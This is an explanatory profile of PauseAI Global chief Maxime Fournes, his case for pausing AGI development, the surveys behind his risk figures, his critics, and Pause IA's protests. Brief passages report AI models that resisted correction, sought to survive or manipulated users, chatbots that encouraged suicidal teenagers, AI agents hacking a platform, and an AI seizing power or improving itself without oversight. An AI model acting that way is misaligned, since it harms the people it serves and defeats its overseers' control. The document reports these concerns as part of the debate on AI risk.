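# Maxime Fournes: from machine-learning engineering to Pause IA

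## From machine-learning engineer to full-time campaigner

Maxime Fournes is a French former machine-learning engineer who campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful general AI systems. Since December 2025 he has been chief executive of PauseAI Global, the Dutch foundation that coordinates the national groups of the PauseAI movement. Before that he ran the movement's French association, Pause IA ("IA" is the French abbreviation of AI). The systems he worries about are built with machine learning, in which engineers train a program on data instead of writing its rules by hand.

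Fournes joined PauseAI six months after it was founded. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma started the movement in Utrecht in May 2023, after stepping away from his job out of concern that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later, it coordinated protests in thirteen countries ahead of an AI summit in Seoul. It now has national groups in countries including Spain, Czechia, Kenya and Australia, and Meindertsma chairs its board.

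PauseAI includes PauseAI US, whose executive director is Holly Elmore, among its national chapters. But in a post about the movement's strategy, Matilda da Rui and Fournes call it "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". Fournes does not lead PauseAI US, and his plans for PauseAI do not cover it.

In France the movement works through Pause IA, a non-profit association in Paris. According to makesense's *Pause IA*, an entry on a French job site, the association aims to alert citizens and public authorities to the grave dangers of the AI race and to press them to oppose it. Boero reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (2026) that the association had called a march in Paris for 14 November 2026, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, in support of an international treaty.

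### What the pause would stop

PauseAI wants developers to stop pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, and to work instead on specialised systems for fields such as medicine, science and education. Fournes set out this demand in *Ni anti-tech, ni techno-optimiste*, an interview that a Belgian economic research group published in Gresea Échos in March 2026. He does not want to end AI research or the use of existing systems.

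Fournes takes his definition of AGI from *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. As he summarises it, an AGI equals or exceeds the human level on every dimension of intelligence that recognised tests can measure. He described the systems of the time as better than adults on some dimensions and worse than children on others. Superintelligence usually means something further off, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. But Fournes thinks an AGI would already be a kind of superintelligence, because it would also run around the clock and process information some fifty times faster than a person, and it could be copied on a huge scale. This is why he draws the line at AGI rather than at something stronger.

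Fournes also often uses the terms "alignment" and "existential risk". Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Before anyone resumes work towards AGI, Fournes wants them to show, in a way others can verify, that a system pursues exactly the goal it was given, respects human values and causes no unforeseen harm. He defines an existential risk as an event that would kill more than 95% of humanity or permanently destroy its potential. He uses "catastrophic risk" for events that cause more than a million deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, such as the 2008 financial crisis.

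### The first career

Fournes's years in the industry are the least publicly documented part of his life. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, the newsletter that announced his appointment in December 2025, covers them in one sentence, which describes a successful career as a machine-learning engineer. The interviewer for Gresea Échos introduced him as a former researcher in deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) and a former lead data scientist, and Fournes did not correct either title. He published *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, where he calls himself an "Ex AI engineer / researcher" in his profile.

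These descriptions are broadly consistent, since engineer, researcher and data scientist are overlapping jobs in this field and one person could easily have held all three. But neither PauseAI, in its announcement, nor Fournes, when he told Gresea Échos about his career change, named an employer or gave dates for the jobs. The only indication of how long he worked in the field comes from obsant.eu (2026), a list of people who warn about AI, whose compiler credits him with more than ten years as an AI expert. The compiler is a third party and may well be repeating Fournes's own account.

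The gap matters a little because hosts and editors introduce him by this background. In their notes to delaware's *AI*, an episode of a podcast that they say usually discusses the promise of the technology, the producers describe a journey "from the heights of AI" to warnings about dangers that Fournes compares to the atomic bomb. The public descriptions are consistent with his being an experienced practitioner, but they do not show how senior he was or whether he ever worked on the kind of large general-purpose model he now wants to stop.

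Engineers remain part of his audience. In June 2026 the alumni magazine of Télécom Paris, a French engineering school, published an interview with him by Jean-Marie Pillot. Its title was a call to act now to keep AI under control. The interview was part of Télécom Paris alumni's *IA et société* (2026), a set of articles on the philosophy of technology. The magazine prints a graduation year after former students' names but not after his, so the interview is not evidence that he studied there.

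### 2020 or 2022

Two accounts exist of what turned him from building AI to opposing its most ambitious form, and they start two years apart.

Fournes told Gresea Échos that from 2020 he began to notice how fast AI was speeding up, and to think that very powerful models might emerge in perhaps 5 to 10 years, where he might once have said a hundred. He took a sabbatical year to think about the implications. He became convinced that things were likely to go very badly unless people deliberately steered AI's development, so he decided to join PauseAI.

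According to PauseAI, Fournes "became increasingly concerned about the risks most had thought were many decades away" after the 2022 release of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, and the boom in AI capabilities around it. PauseAI also says he then took a sabbatical "to weigh up his options", which ended when he joined the organisation in November 2023.

Both accounts can be true because they date different things. Fournes says that in 2020 he made a new estimate of how soon powerful systems might arrive. PauseAI says he became "increasingly" worried in 2022, which allows for some worry before then. He could have shortened his estimate in 2020, kept working for two years, and stopped only when a public product made the forecast hard to ignore.

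The dates support the same conclusion. If the sabbatical lasted a year and led straight into PauseAI, Fournes began it around the end of 2022, just as ChatGPT came out. The interview alone could suggest that he left his job in 2020 or 2021, well before PauseAI existed. But neither account says when the sabbatical began, and this reconstruction fails if he went back to work between the sabbatical and joining PauseAI.

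Fading memory is unlikely to explain the difference. The interview appeared in March 2026, but in it Fournes referred to an automated cyberattack that the AI company Anthropic had disclosed three weeks earlier, in mid-November 2025. That puts the conversation in early December, within days of PauseAI's announcement. The accounts more likely differ because they were given for different purposes. In the interview, Fournes was answering a question about his thinking. PauseAI's version is a short profile by colleagues in a newsletter that also asked for donations, and its readers would recognise the arrival of ChatGPT more readily than a private forecast. His own answer is the better source for what he was thinking, while the profile is more useful for the order of events because it gives the month in which he joined. Neither refers to anything he wrote at the time, so the date of 2020 rests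 on his recollection.

Many engineers who believe that AI is dangerous have stayed in their jobs. Fournes has said something about his own move from belief to activism that appears in neither of the two accounts. In a reply to another LessWrong user, he wrote that it took him more than 30 years to snap out of cynicism and realise that single individuals can have a huge positive effect on the course of history. He did not say when this happened, but the remark suggests that during his sabbatical he had to settle both how serious the danger was and whether there was any point in one person trying to do something about it.

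### From volunteer organiser to French director

Fournes joined in the same month that PauseAI protested outside the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The movement relied on unpaid work then and for some time afterwards. An undated PauseAI list of teams, which describes the organisation as made up almost entirely of volunteers, names Fournes as the head of two. One was Onboarding, whose members welcomed newcomers and helped them find a team or project to join. The other was "Project MM", which the list does not explain. So he worked for the international organisation as well as in France before he became its chief executive.

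PauseAI calls him the former director of its French group and credits him with a period of strong growth there, but does not say when he became director.

Who founded Pause IA is harder to establish. The producers at delaware call Fournes its "co-founder", which implies at least one other founder, but they name no one else. When PauseAI introduced him as its new chief executive, it wrote only that he had been director, though it had every reason to mention a founding role. The two descriptions are compatible, but the claim that he helped to found the association rests on a podcast's introduction, and guests often supply those themselves.

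The founding date is also uncertain. If Fournes was among the founders and had no part in the movement before he joined it, Pause IA was founded in November 2023 or later. In an undated job advertisement, *PauseIA France Director (Vacancy)*, PauseAI referred to an "established Pause IA France association" with its own governance and strategy, but did not say how long it had existed. Under the French law of 1901, an association acquires legal personality when its founders declare it to the authorities and a notice appears in the *Journal officiel*, the state gazette. That notice and the association's statutes would settle the matter. Pause IA's entry on makesense confirms that it is a non-profit with an address on the boulevard de Strasbourg, but gives no founding date or names.

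The vacancy notice also helps distinguish Pause IA's director from its president. Like other French associations, Pause IA is run by a *bureau*, a small group of officers (normally a president, a treasurer and a secretary). The director is an employee on a twelve-month contract at €45,000 to €60,000 a year, who works closely with the bureau but answers to PauseAI's global organising director. One person could therefore hold either position or both. PauseAI gives Fournes only the title of director.

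### The change of leadership in December 2025

Shortly before 11 December 2025, when Fournes was due to speak at an AI conference in Paris, PauseAI announced his move from the French group to PauseAI Global. Clémence Peyrot replaced him as director in France. Outside the movement, the interviewer for Gresea Échos also dated his new position to December 2025, and *Can't We Just Pause AI?*, a 2026 episode of the For Humanity podcast, introduced him as "the new CEO of PauseAI Global".

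French sources tend to call him *président*. He used the word of himself in Gresea Échos, but he was clearly talking about the international movement, where it loosely translates "chief executive". The nearer English equivalent is chair of the board, a post held by Meindertsma. The compiler of the list at obsant.eu called him president of Pause IA in May 2026, five months after Peyrot had become director. Fournes may have held an office in the French association's bureau alongside his international job, but it seems more probable that the compiler carried the title over from PauseAI because the two names are nearly identical.

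Peyrot's background was unlike Fournes's. PauseAI introduced the new French director as a former campaign manager at PAZ, an animal advocacy organisation, and mentioned no work in AI. This fits the vacancy notice, in which PauseAI asked for proven leadership in community organising or activism, experience managing volunteers, a grasp of French politics, an "understanding of AI safety issues" and support for an international treaty. PauseAI did not ask for experience building AI systems.

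## Why Fournes wants a pause, and what critics say

Fournes explained his reasoning most fully in an interview in the March 2026 issue of *Gresea Échos*, titled *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle*. The interviewer raised several objections, mostly from the left. Other contributors to the issue agree with him only partly or worry about quite different things.

### From opaque networks to a halt

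Training a modern AI system adjusts a vast number of values inside a neural network until it performs well. Fournes calls the result a black box and says that even the people who train such a system do not really know what it has learned or what it will do in a given situation. He regards alignment as unsolved and sees no clear route to a solution, even in the distant future.

He adds that AI becomes harder to control as it becomes more powerful. As evidence, he mentions dozens of tests, without naming any, in which models sought to survive, resisted correction or manipulated users. His most concrete example is teenagers who died by suicide after growing attached to chatbots that ended up encouraging them. He treats this as a failure of alignment because no developer intended it. He also worries about misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and about shocks to society, such as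 sudden mass unemployment, but he considers alignment the most solid and most worrying part of the research. His podcast episode for delaware seems to have had a different emphasis, since its producers list cybersecurity and the manipulation of information first and out-of-control AI last.

Fournes told Gresea that the length of the tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling every four to seven months, and had gone from 30 minutes to two hours in a year. The two-hour figure is now well out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, of 12 hours for one of Anthropic's models and at least 16 for a newer one. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a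 new and harder set of tasks. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is below Fournes's range. The hours measure how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, so a 27-hour result does not mean that a model works reliably for 27 hours.

Fournes assumes that regulators need six months to analyse a risk and one to two years to regulate it. At his doubling rates, the tasks AI can do would become about 6 to 180 times longer over that period. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar complaint in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to a tree that needs a whole day to say hello. Fournes concludes that developers should stop working towards AGI until the safeguards exist.

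The weakest step in this argument is Fournes's claim that exponential growth in capability brings exponential growth in risk. METR's hours measure success at mostly software tasks, not harm. Noyon (2026), in *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*, finds a related gap in books and essays that predict extinction. Their examples tend to be existing threats that AI makes worse, such as hacking and bioterrorism, but they conclude that a superintelligence will take over. Noyon does not discuss Fournes, but the criticism partly applies to him. A cyberattack that people direct with AI's help is evidence of misuse, but it is little evidence about whether an AI would turn on everyone. The tests in which models resisted correction are more relevant, and describing one would have strengthened Fournes's case.

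### What would end the pause

Fournes wants researchers to use the pause to work on alignment and specialised AI. He also wants developers to adopt the kind of risk management used in aviation and nuclear power, and wants citizens' conventions and parliaments to debate the future that people want.

He sets two conditions for resuming work towards AGI. Developers must be able to demonstrate alignment, and societies must solve what he calls the problem of governance. Whoever controls an AGI could automate all human work and make decisions at superhuman speed. So people would first have to settle how to share wealth when nobody needs human labour, how to make collective decisions, and how to prevent an unprecedented concentration of power. He thinks it would be too late afterwards, because the balance of power would already be fixed.

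These conditions could make the pause very long. If nobody has a clear route to solving alignment, nobody can say when the first condition might be met, and the second covers questions that societies have argued over for centuries. Fournes partly accepts this, saying that humanity might eventually choose not to build such systems. His standard for alignment is also stricter than the one he borrows from other industries. Aircraft makers must show that risk is below an acceptable threshold, whereas he wants proof that an AI will cause no unforeseen harm. He does not say who would decide whether either condition had been met.

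He applies similar reasoning to the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. He supports the Act but considers it insufficient. He says that if the EU cannot implement even such a measured law, it has no chance of doing better later. As he describes it, the Act classifies AI by use, rating facial recognition as high-risk and a chatbot as low-risk, although a powerful model can serve almost any purpose. He compares this to regulating cars by colour instead of power. He also objects that the Act neither limits the computing power developers may use nor requires permission above a set threshold, and that its provisions take effect only gradually, up to 2027.

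This description leaves out the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Under it, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks. So the EU does have a threshold based on computing power, but Fournes is right on the narrower point that developers don't need advance permission to cross it. He would require permission before any training run above a set size, independent evaluation before release, and an emergency procedure for withdrawing a model found to be dangerous.

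### Where the 30% comes from

According to Fournes, AI safety researchers put the probability of human extinction from AI at about 30% on average. He says even a tenth of that, 3%, would justify an unprecedented mobilisation.

He gave no source for the 30%, but his movement's publications suggest one. Pause IA's *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* and PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* rank people by "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI leads to disaster. Both describe the safety researchers' entry as the average of 44 people's estimates in 2021.

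The organiser sent that survey to about 117 people at OpenAI, DeepMind and several research institutes and funders, and 44 replied. Respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, either because humanity had not done enough technical safety research or because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. A future in which people survive but miss out on something far better could count, so neither of the two questions was specifically about extinction. One respondent complained that the wording covered both that outcome and the destruction of the world, and would have given a lower figure for destruction alone.

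Other surveys used different questions and different groups:

| Who answered | What they estimated | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 people working on long-term AI risk, 2021 | A drastically worse future, for lack of technical safety research | about 30% | 20% |
| The same 44 people | A drastically worse future, because AI did not do what its deployers intended | about 40% | 30% |
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 34% | 25% |
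| AI researchers at large, 2022 | Really bad outcomes, such as human extinction | 14% | 5% |
| AI researchers at large, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, in several wordings | 14–19.4% | 5–10% |

The results for researchers in general come from the research group AI Impacts, as summarised by PauseAI. About 30% is a fair average for how worried the safety field is about a range of terrible outcomes, but these surveys do not support it as an estimate of the risk of extinction. One 2026 respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose power. Fournes defines existential risk to include the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, so the term "existential risk" would have matched the likely source more closely.

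The lower figures have problems too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in an AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the viewpoint of people who expect doom. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that answers change with the framing of the question. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, even writers who expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence object to assigning a single p(doom).

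### What a 3% risk would justify

The second half of his argument does not depend on the 30% figure. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 30% chance of extinction corresponds to 2.5 billion expected deaths, and a 3% chance to 250 million, several times the death toll of the Second World War. Expected deaths are a way to compare an uncertain disaster with more ordinary ones, not a prediction of how many people will die, because in this scenario almost everyone does or nobody does. Typical AI researchers in the surveys above gave figures higher than 3%. However, PauseAI's own list cites a forecasting study in which specialists put the risk at 3%, and the generalist forecasters with the best track records put it at about 0.4%, or some 33 million expected deaths.

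The benefit of a pause depends on how much it would lower the risk, which Fournes does not estimate. If a pause cut the risk from 3% to 2%, it would save 83 million lives in expectation. If it only postponed the same risk, the main benefit would be extra time. A pause could also raise the risk if careful developers stopped while reckless ones continued in secret.

A pause would also delay or prevent any medical advance that only general AI could deliver, and roughly 60 million people die every year. Fournes answers that specialised systems can provide most of the benefits with less danger. He may be right about medicine, but he doesn't compare what the two approaches could achieve. A 3% risk is therefore a good reason to put serious effort into reducing the danger, but further evidence is needed to show that a pause is the best way to do so.

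### How far safety researchers agree

Fournes also told Gresea that independent research in AI safety had unanimously concluded that AI poses catastrophic and existential risks. He may be nearly right if he meant only that nobody in the field puts the risk at zero, but researchers disagree enormously about how large it is. PauseAI itself notes that their answers ranged from about 1% to about 99% in 2021 and from 5% to 95% in 2026. Fournes recommends the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, coordinated by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as a summary of the field. The report says that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI varies greatly.

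People who think the danger is negligible rarely make a career of studying it, so agreement within the field is weaker evidence than it seems. Fournes responds to the suspicion of bias by pointing out that many safety researchers work for modest salaries at non-profit organisations when they could earn millions in commercial laboratories. This suggests that they are sincere, but it does not remove the selection effect. It also does not describe everyone behind his figure, because some of the 44 respondents worked at OpenAI.

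### Whether extinction talk serves the companies

The interviewer suggested that stories about extinction help AI companies by making their products seem all-powerful and the companies seem like responsible guardians. Fournes answered that the idea of extinction from AI came from independent thinkers, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had largely stopped talking about it in public for about a year and a half because it gave them bad press.

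His history of the idea does not show who profits from it now. In the same issue, Hugues Bersini, a computer scientist who co-directs FARI, a Brussels institute for AI in the public interest, responded to Fournes's demand. He said he shared the alarm of Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the field's most eminent scientists. He sees the real risk as loss of control, such as an AI that diverts a hospital's electricity to increase its own output. But he also accused the big technology companies of exploiting scientists' warnings. He did not say whether he supported a pause.

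If the companies had gone quiet about AI's risks, they were soon discussing them again. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI published a warning about self-improving AI in December 2025, the same month as the interview. In January 2026, Semafor reported on a long essay in which Amodei rejected "doomerism" but thought it plausible that an AI might seize power.

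On 4 June 2026, Anthropic itself raised the possibility of a pause. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its own successor without human help. They argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced models, so that society and alignment research could catch up. Anthropic expected to join a slowdown or pause if other leading developers did so in a way that outsiders could verify. It saw less use in stopping alone, because that would only change which developer was ahead.

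Anthropic's proposal is weaker than PauseAI's demand, because it would prepare a way to stop development towards AGI later, whereas Fournes wants it to stop now. Still, one of the companies he had accused of silence was now discussing a pause, and by October others were too. *L'IA hors de sa boîte* (Pajot, 2026), a briefing for the French Institute of International Relations, describes the industry's giants as jointly calling for a pause and regulation.

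This revived the suspicion about motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing days before its proposal. Pajot warns of regulatory capture, where companies shape the rules to suit themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which he blames mainly on OpenAI's poor security settings. If he is right, a company can use talk of uncontrollable AI to excuse its own carelessness. But the timing of the listing proves little, since a pause could protect a leading company's position and could equally restrict the growth its investors were paying for.

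Some critics reject the warnings altogether. In a response to Anthropic, the Internet Governance Project (2026) wrote that people were still around three years after a 2023 open letter called for a pause, and that most "doomers" had retreated to predicting mass unemployment. Three uneventful years are weak evidence against a danger that most forecasters expect later. The supposed retreat also did not last. By September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) was describing an online panic over extinction estimates.

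### Present harms

Another objection is that the fear of extinction draws attention away from damage AI is already doing, such as pollution, surveillance and the exploitation of the workers who label its data. Fournes replied that too few people know about any of the risks, and that those who learn about one kind become more aware of the other. He also argued that regulators who concentrate on today's harms will always be late, and that they should have dealt with deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio) three years earlier.

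Le Mouton numérique is a French collective that criticises digital technology from an anticapitalist and feminist position. Its members told Gresea that surveillance and the displacement of workers come from relations of domination under capitalism, which AI reinforces, rather than from AI itself. They have campaigned against the algorithm that France's family benefits agency uses to choose which claimants to investigate. But they fear that if they won, the agency's staff would carry out just as many unfair checks by hand and the public would lose interest.

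The collective was not replying to Fournes, and he could accept much of what it says. He wants scoring systems of this kind to be public and open to audit, and his condition about governance also concerns who holds power. But the pause would not help benefit claimants, because it would leave existing and specialised systems in use. Fournes argues that faster regulation would prevent future harms, but this does not address the view that the problem is the institutions that use the technology.

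### Open models and a deal with China

The interviewer also asked why he did not campaign to democratise AI instead, through open-source models, public ownership of infrastructure or workers' control over how employers use it. Fournes agreed about control over deployment and did not address public ownership. He supports open-source models until they become capable of catastrophic harm. He compares releasing models beyond that point to publishing the plans of a nuclear bomb, and he thought the newest programming models would already be too dangerous to release as open source.

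Later evidence gives this some support. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. Attackers could do great damage with a freely available model of that kind, although defenders could use it to find and repair the same flaws. Fournes objects that experts who want stronger AI for cybersecurity speed up AI development and so increase the risks everywhere else.

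The last objection is that governments will never agree. Fournes thinks they could if politicians understood the stakes, and that a deal between the United States and China would be enough to impose a worldwide moratorium. He says China understands the risks better and has an interest in a pause because it is behind. That reasoning works less well for the United States, which would be giving up a lead. A country that is behind might also welcome a pause as a chance to catch up.

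Any deal would need inspectors who could detect cheating. Favaro and Clark consider this harder than nuclear arms control, because developers can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo and whoever cheats could take the lead. They add that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. Companies that act without governments may also face a legal obstacle. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that American antitrust law might prevent competitors from agreeing to stop. A treaty between states, which Fournes wants, would largely avoid that problem.

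Noyon looked for a practical plan and found a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It begins in 2029, when an American president has a change of heart and agrees with China to avoid a race. The two countries disclose their computing power, which the group thinks would be fairly easy because few companies supply the chips and satellites can see the data centres. They then stop training new models and allow random inspections to check that data centres run only existing models. To deter cheating, each country builds its new data centres within range of the other's missiles. Noyon finds parts of this comical and the president's change of heart hard to believe. But the scenario at least specifies what inspectors would look for, which Fournes left open in the interview.

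## What Pause IA has done in France

Fournes would prefer to achieve a pause through a deal between the United States and China, which a French association cannot bring about directly. Pause IA has instead timed protests to coincide with international summits, sought press coverage and recruited volunteers. Most of the public evidence comes from announcements before events and from PauseAI's own later summaries, so the association's plans are often clearer than what happened.

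### Before the Paris summit

Evidence is scarcest for the months after Fournes joined in November 2023. PauseAI's list of milestones includes the coordinated protests of May 2024 but names only six of the thirteen countries, not including France. The list has only a handful of entries, so French volunteers may still have protested then or earlier.

Pause IA had larger plans for the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its *Presentation Document*, written to attract partners, proposed a day of talks and debates on 8 or 9 February, with the working title "Solutions Forum for Human-Compatible AI". The association hoped for more than 200 participants and at least ten partner organisations. The programme was to include a competition for young researchers and Pause IA's own proposal for an international treaty. Fournes was one of two contacts, so he already had a public role in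 the association. Pause IA had not yet confirmed an auditorium when it wrote the document, and it is unclear whether the conference took place.

### Protesting at the AI Action Summit

PauseAI's *Next International Protest* called for protests in 18 cities, including Paris, between 7 and 11 February. PauseAI objected that the summit's organisers had planned to discuss the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance, but had left very little time for safety. It asked governments to work on treaties against serious and existential risks, plan international bodies to enforce them, and share good practice. PauseAI restated its wider aim of a pause in the same call, but asked the delegates only to start on the rules and institutions that a pause would need. A petition also asked the organisers and national delegations to put safety first, and Vinje (2025) reminded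 its signatories of this six days before the summit.

PauseAI later described this round of protests as larger than the one in May 2024, but gave no turnout and no separate account of Paris. The Paris protest probably went ahead, since PauseAI has also said that French newspapers covered Pause IA's protests. Around 20 people gathered in Parliament Square in London, according to Jones in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*. Paris may have drawn more as the host city.

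The summit did not focus on safety. *AI Action Summit*, by the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, quotes President Emmanuel Macron telling the summit "We want to accelerate". *AI Summit* (2025), by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, describes a flurry of investment announcements and a shift towards deregulation. Both groups opposed the summit's direction, but Macron's meaning is clear. Protests that week had little chance of changing the result because the organisers had already set the agenda.

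### Hiatus and the other opponents

Several other groups opposed the summit, mostly for different reasons. On 7 February, students from AGAIP (2025), a Paris anti-industrial assembly, blocked a university building to start a debate about AI and stop classes that they said celebrated technological development. The philosopher Éric Sadin and a national journalists' union organised a 10 February counter-summit on AI's effects on work and daily life. Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices (2025), an alliance of artists' and authors' unions, backed it.

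The broadest opposition came from Hiatus, a coalition that La Quadrature du Net initiated. It published its manifesto, *L’IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux*, on 7 February. The 22 initial signatories included representatives of the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (a human rights association), the campaign group Attac, the trade union Solidaires, and unions of teachers, magistrates and lawyers. Le Mouton numérique, the anticapitalist collective that spoke to Gresea, was also among the 22, but Pause IA was not.

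Hiatus objects to the spread of AI through public services, workplaces and homes. Its manifesto says that AI already worsens discrimination and the exploitation of workers and increases water and energy use. It does not mention extinction or loss of control. The coalition demands democratic control over the technology and drastic limits on its uses. The pause Fournes wants would leave existing systems in use, so it would not meet that demand. Fournes supports the AI Act as a first step, though an insufficient one, whereas Hiatus considers it mainly a way to promote a growing market.

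Hiatus also has an easier political task in one respect, because French institutions could decide on their own to stop using an AI system in a benefits office or to stop subsidising the industry. Hiatus thinks Europe has probably already lost the AI race and that public money spent on catching up is wasted. Pause IA has to persuade French people to press for an agreement whose most important parties are in other countries, because French institutions cannot stop an American or Chinese company from training a more powerful model.

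The coalition's members also bring an audience. A teachers' union can raise AI in schools with its existing members, while Pause IA has to recruit most of its supporters to a new cause. This matters if politicians respond mainly to organised voters. But a broad coalition can find it hard to agree on specifics, and Hiatus's founding text does not say which uses of AI should end first. *France*, a report by the German technology news site heise, notes that the coalition promised joint actions in the following months to turn the manifesto into policy.

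Hiatus and Fournes share some common ground. Hiatus accepts that some applications might serve the public interest, which is close to Fournes's support for specialised AI. Limits on data centres could address Hiatus's concerns about energy and water and also slow the training of larger models, although only where the limits applied. Noyon compares the dispute with one about the climate some ten years earlier, when critics said that people who warned of collapse were neglecting who would suffer, when, and for whose benefit. More measured accounts then prevailed, but he finds the warnings of catastrophe hard to dismiss entirely.

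The two kinds of opposition were still largely separate in November 2026. The Paris-region branch of Soulèvements de la Terre, an environmental protest movement, was due to hold an evening against AI on 5 November, nine days before Pause IA's march for a treaty. According to *Penser Demain #3. Résister à l’IA-bsurde*, an entry in the activist calendar L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, its two panels would cover the extraction and exploitation behind AI, and its use for control and repression. The announced programme included nothing on a treaty or on uncontrollable AI.

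### Recruiting and lobbying

Between the two Paris actions, PauseAI advertised for a paid director in France. The post had eight areas of responsibility, including national campaigns, local groups, partnerships, the press and contact with parliamentarians. PauseAI told applicants that success in the job would depend largely on how many active members they helped to recruit.

The director was also to set up and support local groups in French cities and train volunteers to run them. The advertisement does not include the number or locations of any existing groups. When PauseAI announced Fournes's promotion in December 2025, it described the growth in the French group's numbers as impressive but gave no figures.

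Fournes has mentioned being received at the French Senate. That could mean a formal committee hearing, a meeting with one senator, or a conversation with a senator's staff. The Senate publishes accounts of its committee hearings, so a formal appearance should be easy to confirm, but a private meeting might not appear in any public record. Any of these would show that someone in parliament was willing to listen, but not that senators supported a pause.

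### Thirty articles and 100,000 views

PauseAI said that French news publications had run about 30 articles on Pause IA's protests. It also said that Fournes had appeared in television discussions and on many podcasts, and that many of the episodes had passed 100,000 views. It did not name any of the articles or episodes.

Some of his media work is easy to confirm. The producers at delaware, Gresea and the alumni magazine of Télécom Paris all interviewed him, but they did not report on protests, and Gresea is Belgian. Clubic, a French technology news site, and the news site L'Internaute covered the march of November 2026, eleven months after PauseAI gave its total, so those articles cannot be among the 30 either. They make the claim more plausible by showing that French news sites were willing to write about the association's protests, but they do not confirm the number.

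Even if the total is accurate, 30 articles might reflect 30 reporters' interest or a few widely copied stories, because news sites often republish the same agency report. The podcast figures are also hard to interpret, since a popular host brings an existing audience and a view does not show how long someone watched. Still, several episodes with 100,000 views each would have reached far more people than a street protest of the size seen in London.

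### The march of 14 November 2026

Pause IA's best-documented protest is its march for an international treaty on AI, held with another campaign group, Stop The AI Race. According to the organisers' notice in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, the march was meant to ask Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to agree to stop the AI arms race. Trump was due to travel to China four days later for the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, and to meet Xi there. The organisers also announced marches in three American cities on the day of the Paris march.

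The notice set out a two-hour programme:

| Time | Plan |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | Gather near the American embassy, on the place de la Concorde |
| 11:30 | March along the Seine to the Alma |
| 12:00 | Rally near the Chinese embassy, on the avenue George V |
| 12:20 | March to the Trocadéro |
| 12:40 | Final rally opposite the Eiffel Tower |

The organisers chose the Trocadéro because the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights there in 1948. The route also let the marchers put the demand to both governments equally, which suits a campaign for the two countries to stop together. Eight days before the march, Boero called the route highly symbolic in the headline of his Clubic article.

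The evening before, L'Internaute's *Manifestations du 14 novembre* (2026) still listed the march with the same hours and route. No report from the march or turnout figure has come to light from the police, the organisers or the press, so it remains unclear how many people came, who spoke or whether either embassy responded.

L'Internaute reported that the authorities expected 30,000 to 60,000 people across all of that Saturday's demonstrations in Paris. It described three others before mentioning the AI march: a protest against a bill on police use of weapons, a march against violence towards children, and a rally by the Gilets jaunes (yellow vests) against the cost of living. Euronews' headline on the day, *Vie chère, moyens pour l'éducation, protection infantile* (2026), listed the cost of living, education funding and child protection. The date suited the diplomatic calendar, but the march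 had to compete with larger protests for space in the French news.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, five days after the march. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. AI systems would not be allowed to launch major military action on their own. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and says that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it.

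The agreement, as Bessent described it, would limit how armed forces may use AI if both countries keep to it, but it would not limit how powerful the systems may become. A laboratory could train a far more capable model without breaking it. The marchers had asked for an end to competition between the two countries, whereas Bessent said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead of China's and that the competition would not affect the agreement.

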